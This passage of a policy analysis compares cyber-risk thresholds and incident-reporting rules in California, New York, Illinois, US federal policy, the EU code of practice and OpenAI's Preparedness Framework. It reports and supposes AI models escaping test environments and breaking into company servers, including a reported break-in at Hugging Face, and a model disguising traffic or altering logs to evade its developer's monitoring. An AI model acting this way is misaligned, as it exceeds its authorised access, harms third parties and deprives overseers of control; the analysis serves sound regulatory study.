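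These choices acquire some legal force because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A complaint about OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this duty. If a company ignored its framework's threshold for helping human hackers, the attorney general could point to the published promise. The company could answer that the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so anything it wrote about other risks was voluntary. The statute's wording gives some support to both arguments.

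The narrow definition also affects other duties. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new model, but not its findings about how useful the model is to human attackers. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban might not cover a false claim that a model is of no use to ransomware gangs. The act protects an employee who warns the authorities about a danger to the public if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. If the danger is that people will use the model to write exploits, the employee would have to show that the company had broken one of the act's other rules, or rely on older whistleblower laws.

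California's Department of Technology must review parts of the law every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Its recommendations must cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. They need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has no duty to reconsider the cyber clause, even if most serious attacks in the coming years involve people and models working together.

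### Reporting a break-in that injures no one

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute gives four definitions:

- death or physical injury as a result of someone accessing a frontier model's weights without permission, altering them or stealing them
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
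- death or physical injury because a frontier model got out of control
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The item on deception does not apply if the behavior occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Suppose a developer is testing a new model on hacking exercises inside a closed network. The model finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a software company's server to look for the answers, copies some files and stops. Nobody is hurt, and the software company spends $40,000 on cleanup. Something like this has already happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

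Most of the definitions plainly do not cover the break-in. Nobody tampered with the model's weights, and the loss of control did not injure anyone. The break-in was arguably an unsupervised cyberattack, but a catastrophic risk materializes only when the catastrophe happens, and the harm was $40,000, far below the $1 billion threshold. A court would probably reject the argument that any harm from a dangerous act counts as a catastrophic risk materializing, because that reading would make the injury requirements in the neighboring definitions almost pointless.

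The remaining item, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. If the model disguised its traffic or altered the logs to keep the testers from noticing, the developer may have to report the incident. The exception for evaluations would probably not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to find out whether the model deceives its own developer. The developer would still have to decide whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. An unplanned break-in at a real company seems good evidence of that, though a developer could argue that it already knew how capable the model was. If the model went through an unguarded opening without hiding anything, the developer does not have to report it.

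Under the July draft, the $40,000 bill would have been enough to meet the definition, because the draft counted loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum. It also covered deception of the developer, whether or not it increased catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. The Assembly committee described the later amendments as limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. The amendments went further, because a loss of control that harms only property no longer fits the definition unless the damage reaches the catastrophic threshold.

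The statute requires a developer to notify an authority within 24 hours only if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An attack on a hospital's ventilators could qualify, but the break-in at the software company would not. Some guidance for companies suggests that the rule is broader. *AI at the Frontier* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) gives the example of a developer having to notify an authority within 24 hours if a model autonomously initiates a cyberattack.

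The state might still learn of the break-in in other ways. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An honest assessment ought to include a model's escape from its test. The software company could also file a report, since the reporting system is open to the public, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

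### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally used its own term, "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text and kept some of New York's provisions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm".

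The cyber clauses in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) match California's word for word, including the phrase about human oversight. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and use the $1 billion floor, the single-incident rule and California's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

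A developer thus faces the same definition in California, New York and Illinois, so it does not have to run three sets of assessments. But the copied wording leaves the same gap in each state, because the cyber clause does not cover an attack that people direct with a model's help. The test break-in at the software company would not be reportable in any of the three.

The main differences concern what happens once an incident meets the definition:

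| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
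| Independent audits | None required | None in the disclosure duties | Yearly from 2028 |
| Official review of the law | Three definitions of models and developers | Any recommended updates | Any recommended updates |

The shorter deadlines are less demanding than they look because they start only once a developer has reason to believe that an incident meets one of the four definitions. An event that caused little damage may never trigger them.

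The Illinois audits could make more difference. An outside auditor with access to unredacted documents will check whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor will be able to find that a company ignored its cyber threshold, but the act doesn't specify how high that threshold should have been, so a company with a lax one could pass. Officials in New York and Illinois can propose changes to any part of their state's law, including the cyber clause, in yearly reports that begin in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

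### A classified federal threshold

President Trump's executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), instead tells federal agencies to create a classified process to "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other officials. The order itself doesn't specify an amount of damage, a number of deaths or a level of training compute.

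This is a capability threshold in form, and it is closer to a function-based definition than to one based on harm or uplift. The published text refers to what a model can do, without specifying a harm to be prevented, an attacker or a baseline. But it does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The secret benchmark might measure how well a model finds zero-days, builds exploits or crosses a defended network. It might also compare people working with and without the model, which would make it a test of uplift.

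The events behind Trump's order give some idea of what officials had in mind. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the order to the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious vulnerabilities on their own and at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. This capability is close to the cyber example in President Biden's 2023 order, although that order made its description public. Because Trump's order has no compute figure, it avoids Newsom's main objection to SB 1047.

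Keeping the test and its threshold secret prevents developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold, and prevents foreign governments from learning which defenses the agency thinks a model can defeat. However, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold makes sense, and a developer cannot run the test before it approaches the government. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which may help the companies but gives little help to anyone else.

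Being a covered frontier model brings no legal duties. The order asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can find out whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order expressly bars reading the framework as authority for a mandatory license. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates substantial machinery, including the classified benchmarks and the review period before release.

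The order treats the same capability as both a danger and a resource. Another provision calls for the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore wants defenders to have early access to models that cross the secret threshold. This is a sensible approach to dual use, provided the trusted partners can find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers get a comparable model. The state laws have no similar provision because they start from the harm a model could cause and give no role to the people it might protect.

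*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration completed the framework by its August deadline, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies. The tests measure models' offensive capabilities before wider release. The NSA's access to models has been uneven. In late June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency could no longer use one of Anthropic's models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by late August the agency's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the testing program. A threshold that depends on voluntary access can identify only the models that developers choose to submit.

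The federal and state definitions can easily give different results for the same model. A model that is excellent at turning newly announced flaws into exploits, but needs a skilled person to plan and run an attack, could well cross the NSA's threshold. But it would pose no catastrophic risk under the cyber clause in California, New York and Illinois, because a person would direct each attack.

The order also has a crime provision, which uses a much older test. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer "without authorization". The export rules have a similar condition about using an item without the system owner's permission. The authorization test needs no severity floor, and it distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal intruder even if both use the same exploit. It would apply to the ransomware group in the hospital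 case, whose attack the state definitions do not cover.

The order works less well for the model that broke out of its test. The software company did not authorize the access, but the order is aimed at people who use AI to break in, and the main federal computer crime law generally requires them to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The testers told the model to solve an exercise, and none of them meant it to enter anyone's server.

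## The EU code of practice: cyber offence as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Unlike the American state laws, it sets no number of deaths or amount of damage. Article 3(65) instead requires the risk to be specific to such models' "high-impact capabilities", to have a significant impact on the EU market, and to be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build products on a model. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

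High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Suppose only two models can write exploits for a fully updated browser this year, and forty can next year. Browser users would be in more danger, but a developer could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

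The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, after appointing independent experts to lead the drafting. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

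Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Developers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. In early 2026 a newsletter item, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

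The experts who wrote the chapter expected it to bind far fewer companies than that. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers. They asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models. That limit would spare developers of ordinary models a lot of paperwork, but it would also strengthen the argument about browsers.

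### The cyber entry

An appendix to the code lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess all four for every model the chapter covers, so they cannot skip cyber offence by claiming that it is not a systemic risk for their model.

The cyber entry combines all three kinds of definition. It opens with an outcome, "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Critical systems are only an example, so a large enough attack on retailers could count, as it could under SB 53. The word "enabling" also covers attacks that people direct with a model's help, which the cyber clauses in California, New York and Illinois leave out.

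The entry then adds an uplift test, under which the risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve in offensive operations. A model that lets an untrained office clerk break into a company is an example of the first. The second covers a model that lets an experienced team attack 500 water companies in a week instead of five, even if it is no use to beginners.

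The description ends with a list of functions: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. The list follows the words "e.g. through", so these are ways a model might help an attacker, not systemic risks in themselves. Calif's researchers used a model to find vulnerabilities and generate exploits in their work on PHP, but under the code a developer would ask what the same ability would do for criminals.

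It is less clear how the outcome test and the uplift test fit together. In the invented hospital case, the attack was large but hardly sophisticated, since the group bought its ransomware and exploited a flaw that the vendor had already patched. The glossary says that "including", like other forms of the word, introduces the minimum that a term covers. Help that significantly lowers the barriers for criminals therefore seems to count whether or not the result is sophisticated. For doubtful cases, a recital refers readers to the probability and severity of harm and to the Act's definition of systemic risk. These criteria should exclude a model whose only contribution is to help teenagers deface a bakery's website.

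The cyber offence entry sets no minimum severity and states no baseline, and the glossary does not define "significantly" or "large-scale". The code describes attackers much more exactly in its part on protecting a model's weights from theft. It describes a non-state attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The attacker starts with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. A developer could use this description for the cyber offence entry and ask whether three amateurs with the model could do what that team does, but the code does not require this.

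### Where the uplift test came from

The drafters started from recital 110 of the AI Act, which lists risks that international discussions had already identified. The recital describes cyber risk by function, referring to offensive capabilities such as "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", but describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in terms of lower barriers to entry. President Biden's 2023 executive order made the same distinction.

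In the final code, the weapons and cyber entries use nearly the same wording on uplift. In the cyber entry, the drafters put the large-scale attack first and listed the recital's functions as examples, with attack scaling added. This was an improvement, because a list of functions alone would have raised the problems that Bratus found in the Wassenaar controls.

The experts have explained the process only in general terms. An introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes its changes to feedback on the second draft. The statement accompanying the final text mentions difficult trade-offs, legal constraints, and several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and independent experts, but it does not discuss the cyber entry.

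### From a scenario to a decision

Before releasing a model, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment, which starts with writing scenarios in which the risk might materialize. For example, a criminal group with no one who can write exploits might use the model to turn newly announced flaws into working attacks, then break into electricity distributors before they install the patches.

The developer then gathers evidence, some of which does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. The rest comes from evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. The code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. The developer also has to build a risk model.

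Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can do so in almost any format. One developer might write "unlikely" and "high impact". Another might write that it expects a 2% to 5% chance per year of an attack costing €200 million to €800 million, or an average loss of €4 million to €40 million a year. Both formats are acceptable, but an outsider can check the arithmetic and assumptions only in the second.

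Next, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to judge the model against systemic risk tiers, which it has set in advance in a document called a framework. The developer must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, and they must be measurable. It may also build risk estimates into them, but it does not have to. The developer in the example might set its tiers like this:

- Tier 1: the model writes working exploits for 10% of newly patched flaws within a day.
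- Tier 2: it does so for 50% of them.
- Tier 3: it breaks into a hardened network without human help.

If the model succeeds on 38% of the flaws, it has reached tier 1. But the developer also has to include a safety margin, because tests may understate the model's ability, the model may later improve, and users may get around its safeguards. If the developer's engineers think better prompting could add 15 percentage points, the model could reach 53%, and the developer would be wise to treat it as tier 2.

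The code requires at least one tier above the model's current level, so if a model broke into the hardened network, the developer would have to write a tier 4. The developer therefore always has a next threshold to watch for, but does not have to name a final one.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This rule applies during training too, whereas SB 1047 would have banned only release and some other uses. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must take measures such as withholding or recalling the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Reaching a tier does not by itself stop a project. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires, and a developer that adds them may conclude that the remaining risk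 is acceptable.

This procedure resembles the one that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended in 2024, and Anderljung was also a vice-chair for the code. But the code leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The developer sets the threshold

Suppose two companies each build a model that writes working exploits for 38% of newly patched flaws. The first has set a tier at 30% and gives the exploit-writing version only to security firms it has vetted. The second has set its tier at 60% and offers the model to everyone. Both tiers are measurable and based on capabilities, and each company has a higher tier that its model has not reached. The code defines the harm, but each company has decided for itself the level of hacking ability at which it will act.

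The code limits this freedom. Each company has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the tiers must be "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. If most of the industry sets a tier near 30%, the second company will have trouble defending 60%. SB 1047 would have let a court make a similar comparison. Such comparisons help only if the other developers are careful. If the whole industry settled on 60%, a regulator would have little basis for objecting.

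The main check is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Signatories must send it an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They normally also have to send a report on the model by the time of release, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can therefore see that the two companies drew different conclusions from the same result.

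Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this kind of access is not enough, because the office enforces definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. She points out that deciding what counts as safe, or when to stop testing, is a choice rather than a technical finding, and proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. The taxonomy would not itself close the gap between 30% and 60%, but it would make the gap public, and the resulting embarrassment might close it.

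There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose. The people who build a model usually know best how to bring out its abilities, and a fixed test would quickly become outdated. A percentage written into the text in 2025 could well have been useless by 2026, and the experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. These are reasons to keep a particular test out of the code, but the Commission could still publish a minimum level of cyber ability as guidance and revise it every few months.

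### Forecasting the next tier

Companies also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the framework must explain the assumptions behind it. For example, a company might put the chance of reaching its next cyber tier at 20% by March and 60% by September. This would give the AI Office some warning. Electricity distributors could in principle get some warning from the framework's published summary, although it may leave out sensitive details.

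The code allows developers to use joint forecasts. These would help reduce the temptation to give a conveniently late date, but they are difficult to make when each company has its own tiers. A joint forecast of "tier 2" is meaningless if one company's tier 2 is an exploit for half of all newly patched flaws and another's is a break-in at a simulated bank. The companies would first have to agree on at least one common test, which the AI Office could then use to compare their thresholds.

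### The offence-defence balance

An appendix to the code lists possible sources of systemic risk. "Offensive cyber capabilities" come first among the model's abilities. The "offence-defence balance" appears further down, among the circumstances of a model's release. The term usually refers to how easy it is to attack compared with defend, but the code mentions only the attackers' side, meaning the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model. A separate item covers the vulnerability of the environment the model could affect, which could include slow patching and poor defences.

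A developer could use the balance to support a lower estimate of risk. Suppose its model can exploit flaws in a remote-access product that 10,000 organizations use. The developer gives the model to the product's vendor two months before the public release, and by the release 80% of the organizations have installed the resulting patch. The developer could then reasonably base its estimate on the 2,000 organizations that are still exposed. The code's examples of safeguards include staged access, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first.

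The calculation is too favorable to the developer in some ways. The 2,000 organizations that have not patched may include a disproportionate number of hospitals and small utilities, which have few technical staff. The patch also lets attackers compare the old code with the new, as they could with PHP. Giving one vendor a head start does not help the makers of other software in which the model can find flaws.

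Estimates of the number of attackers leave even more room for judgment, as they did in the SB 1047 example. Low capacity among attackers can lower or raise the estimated risk. If few criminals can write exploits, few can misuse a model that needs expert handling, but a model that needs no expertise will make a much greater difference to those who can't write them.

Benefits to defenders count only so far as they make successful attacks less likely or less damaging. The test in Measure 4.2 is whether the risk is acceptable, and there is no provision for accepting a larger risk because the model is very useful to security firms. A recital does encourage methods that reduce risks while preserving beneficial abilities, but its example comes from biology. The EU plainly wants the defensive benefits. The *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls advanced AI cyber capabilities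 a "critical asset" for the Union's security. But a company could withhold such a model from everyone without breaching the code, even if European defenders would have gained more from it than attackers.

### Reporting attacks within days

The code's rules on incidents are more specific than its cyber entry. A signatory has to send the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, an initial report if its model's involvement led directly or indirectly to certain results. Suspecting such a link "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. Except in exceptional circumstances, the deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

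| Result | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

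The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that.

The ransomware attack on forty hospitals would fall under several rows. The two-day deadline might not apply, because the hospitals rebuilt their systems and the disruption, which ended after nine days, may not count as irreversible. Because the attack was a serious breach, the developer would still have to report it within five days of learning of its model's role, even though criminals had directed every step.

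In the other invented case, a model escaped from a test and broke into a software company's server, causing $40,000 in cleanup costs. Under the three state laws, the developer might never have to report this. The code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches and requires no injury or minimum loss, so it seems the developer would have to report the breach within five days if it was "serious", a word the code does not define.

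A developer that wanted to avoid reporting the break-in would have one better argument, based on the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident. That definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in a conflict. On this reading, the developer would have to report the break-in only if $40,000 counted as serious harm to property. But the five-day deadline would then rarely apply, and the code's recitals call for interpreting the code in line with its purpose, so the AI Office would have good grounds to reject the argument.

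Even if the developer won that dispute, the break-in would probably be a "near miss", which the code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. If a near miss casts real doubt on whether the risk is acceptable, the developer may have to reassess its framework or update its report on the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This does not prove that OpenAI missed the five-day deadline, which runs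 from when the company learned its models were involved.

That same month, the AI Office met the signatories to discuss the "marginal-risk" clauses that some companies include in their frameworks. Under such a clause, a developer could consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors had begun to do so (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The office told the companies that they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures.

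For hacking, a marginal-risk clause in effect adds a rival's model to the baseline against which uplift is measured. If every company uses one, the first careless release raises the baseline for all of them. The office's answer is to allow these clauses but not as a routine measure.

On August 2, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts behind the code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Testing each new model's hacking ability seriously, with enough skill to bring out its full ability, would occupy a good part of a team of 36.

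So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies had been preparing their responses to the code, and OpenAI had published an account of how it complies. On September 11, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told companies to get their models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

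The European Commission's guidance on the code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), gives companies a detailed checklist for deciding who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk. Clear responsibilities make it easier to find out who approved a cyber tier, but the guidance doesn't cover where a company should set the tier.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify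 those declarations. The Commission's question about risk assessments partly addresses this concern, since a full answer would have to include whether either company had lowered a cyber tier, or added a safeguard to one, after its models had acted outside their tests.

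## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds

OpenAI sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It wrote the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, both before SB 53 made such promises enforceable in California. Both versions have High and Critical levels of cyber capability, but the second changed the levels and what OpenAI has to do when a model reaches one.

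### The 2023 and 2025 versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded cyber risk on four levels. A model at the Low level helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A model at the Medium level made them more productive at hacking itself, for example by more than doubling their speed at turning a known exploit into an attack. Medium was therefore a test of uplift, while High and Critical described what the model could do alone.

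OpenAI set the High level at scarce, valuable exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything, because attackers can already buy weaker ones cheaply. It left the discovery of vulnerabilities alone out of the Low level, reasoning that the harm comes from using an exploit against a target.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the second version, which dropped the Low and Medium levels because the company had not used them in its decisions. The table compares the two versions.

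| Part | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the category | Using a model to attack computer systems | Tools and operations for both defense and offense |
| High | Builds high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations |
| Critical, first route | Builds zero-day exploits for all software projects alone | Builds them for many hardened, critical systems alone |
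| Critical, second route | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Unchanged |
| What the level measures | Risk, scored before and after safeguards | Ability, with safeguards assessed separately |
| Effect of High | No release if the score is still High after safeguards | Release only with sufficient safeguards |
| Effect of Critical | No further development if the score is still Critical after safeguards | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

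Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could lower a model's score to Medium by training it to refuse, and then release it. Under version 2, the model stays High however well it refuses, and OpenAI has to argue separately that its safeguards are good enough. Version 2 is clearer because outsiders can see what the model can do even if they disagree about the safeguards.

Version 2 also made Critical easier to reach by changing "all" software projects to "many". This was an improvement, because no tester could have confirmed that a model could break all of them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2023 text, had called the document very vague in places and its Critical thresholds too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of version 2, still said the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high".

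### A harm-based filter and function-based thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses harm to decide which capabilities the company tracks. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that means only $200 billion, it is 200 times the damage threshold in SB 53. The hypothetical ransomware attack on forty hospitals cost at most $550 million, so it would take more than 360 such attacks to reach $200 billion. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

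A capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
- The harm could reach the severity floor.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using existing tools without frontier AI. The framework gives tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
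- People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly remedy it.

The 2021 date is useful because it keeps later models out of the baseline, so the savings from successive releases add up. But OpenAI applies this baseline when choosing its categories, and the cyber thresholds themselves don't specify a date or an attacker. The High threshold for biological weapons repeats the baseline and specifies that the model would be helping novices with a basic technical background.

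OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, so once it has decided to track cyber capability, nobody has to estimate damage to apply them. This is close to the method that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended, except that the framework does not show how OpenAI derived these abilities from an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI writes in the framework that removing bottlenecks "may upset" the balance between offense and defense, but includes no calculation linking that to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

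### What the thresholds cover

A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework gives two examples. A model might automate an entire attack on a target that is "reasonably hardened", or it might automatically find and exploit the kinds of flaw that matter in real operations.

A bottleneck is whatever limits the number of attacks, usually skilled labor. Suppose a gang has one member who can write exploits, and he finishes two a month. A model that lets him finish twenty has removed the bottleneck, even though he still does some of the work. Because the threshold introduces its two examples with the word "including", such a model could count as High without full automation. The review of version 2 read the threshold more narrowly, objecting that High required "automating" although models might massively boost human hackers before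 they could automate the work. The framework's wording favors the broader reading, but the main tests that OpenAI later used for High all measured a model working alone. A model that made people ten times faster but finished little by itself could therefore have stayed below the threshold in practice.

The word "existing" causes a different problem. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, the next model arguably doesn't remove an existing one. OpenAI would be unwise to rely on this argument, because it would exempt every developer except the first.

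The framework does not define "reasonably hardened" either. The best guide is OpenAI's later remark that its simulated networks did not represent hardened targets because they lacked defenses and monitoring that might disrupt an attack. By that standard, a hardened network needs monitoring for intruders as well as up-to-date software. OpenAI also considers flaws in web applications less broadly relevant to operations than flaws in operating systems. A bug in one shop's checkout page would matter little, but the PHP flaw that Calif's researchers exploited would surely be relevant because so many websites run on PHP.

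A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. In the first, it can use tools to build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-protected, real-world critical systems "without human intervention". "Of all severity levels" must mean that the model's abilities extend to the most severe flaws, since a literal reading would exclude a model that found only those. "Many" is harder to interpret, and OpenAI gives no number.

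"Without human intervention" could mean that nobody helps after the model starts, or only that nobody steers it closely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, paraphrases it as "without a person guiding each step", which is the looser meaning. A model that needed a hint twice a day might qualify under that paraphrase but not under the framework's wording. SB 53 has a similar phrase about human oversight, but it describes the attack itself, while OpenAI's phrase describes what the model can do. A model can therefore be Critical even if people closely supervise every use.

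The second route covers a model that, given a general goal, can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets. The difficulty is in the planning. The 2023 version showed this more clearly because its High level included a model that could execute a detailed strategy written by someone else.

Neither threshold mentions malice or permission, and the category explicitly includes tools for defense. Calif's PHP exploit was evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, could do for anyone. Leaving out intent makes sense for a test that a company runs before release, when the model has no outside users. But it also means the rating doesn't indicate whether the model will help attackers more than defenders.

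### What OpenAI has to do at each level

For models that reach the High threshold, OpenAI promises security controls to protect them, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI also promises to help improve cyberdefense.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule requires only that they be specified, but other passages require safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the company also has to put them in place. OpenAI still decides what the standard is, and therefore how long a halt lasts.

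In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it already believed its Astra model might have reached Critical.

An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than relying on test scores alone. This prevents one badly designed test from determining the rating, but it makes the rating hard for anyone else to reproduce.

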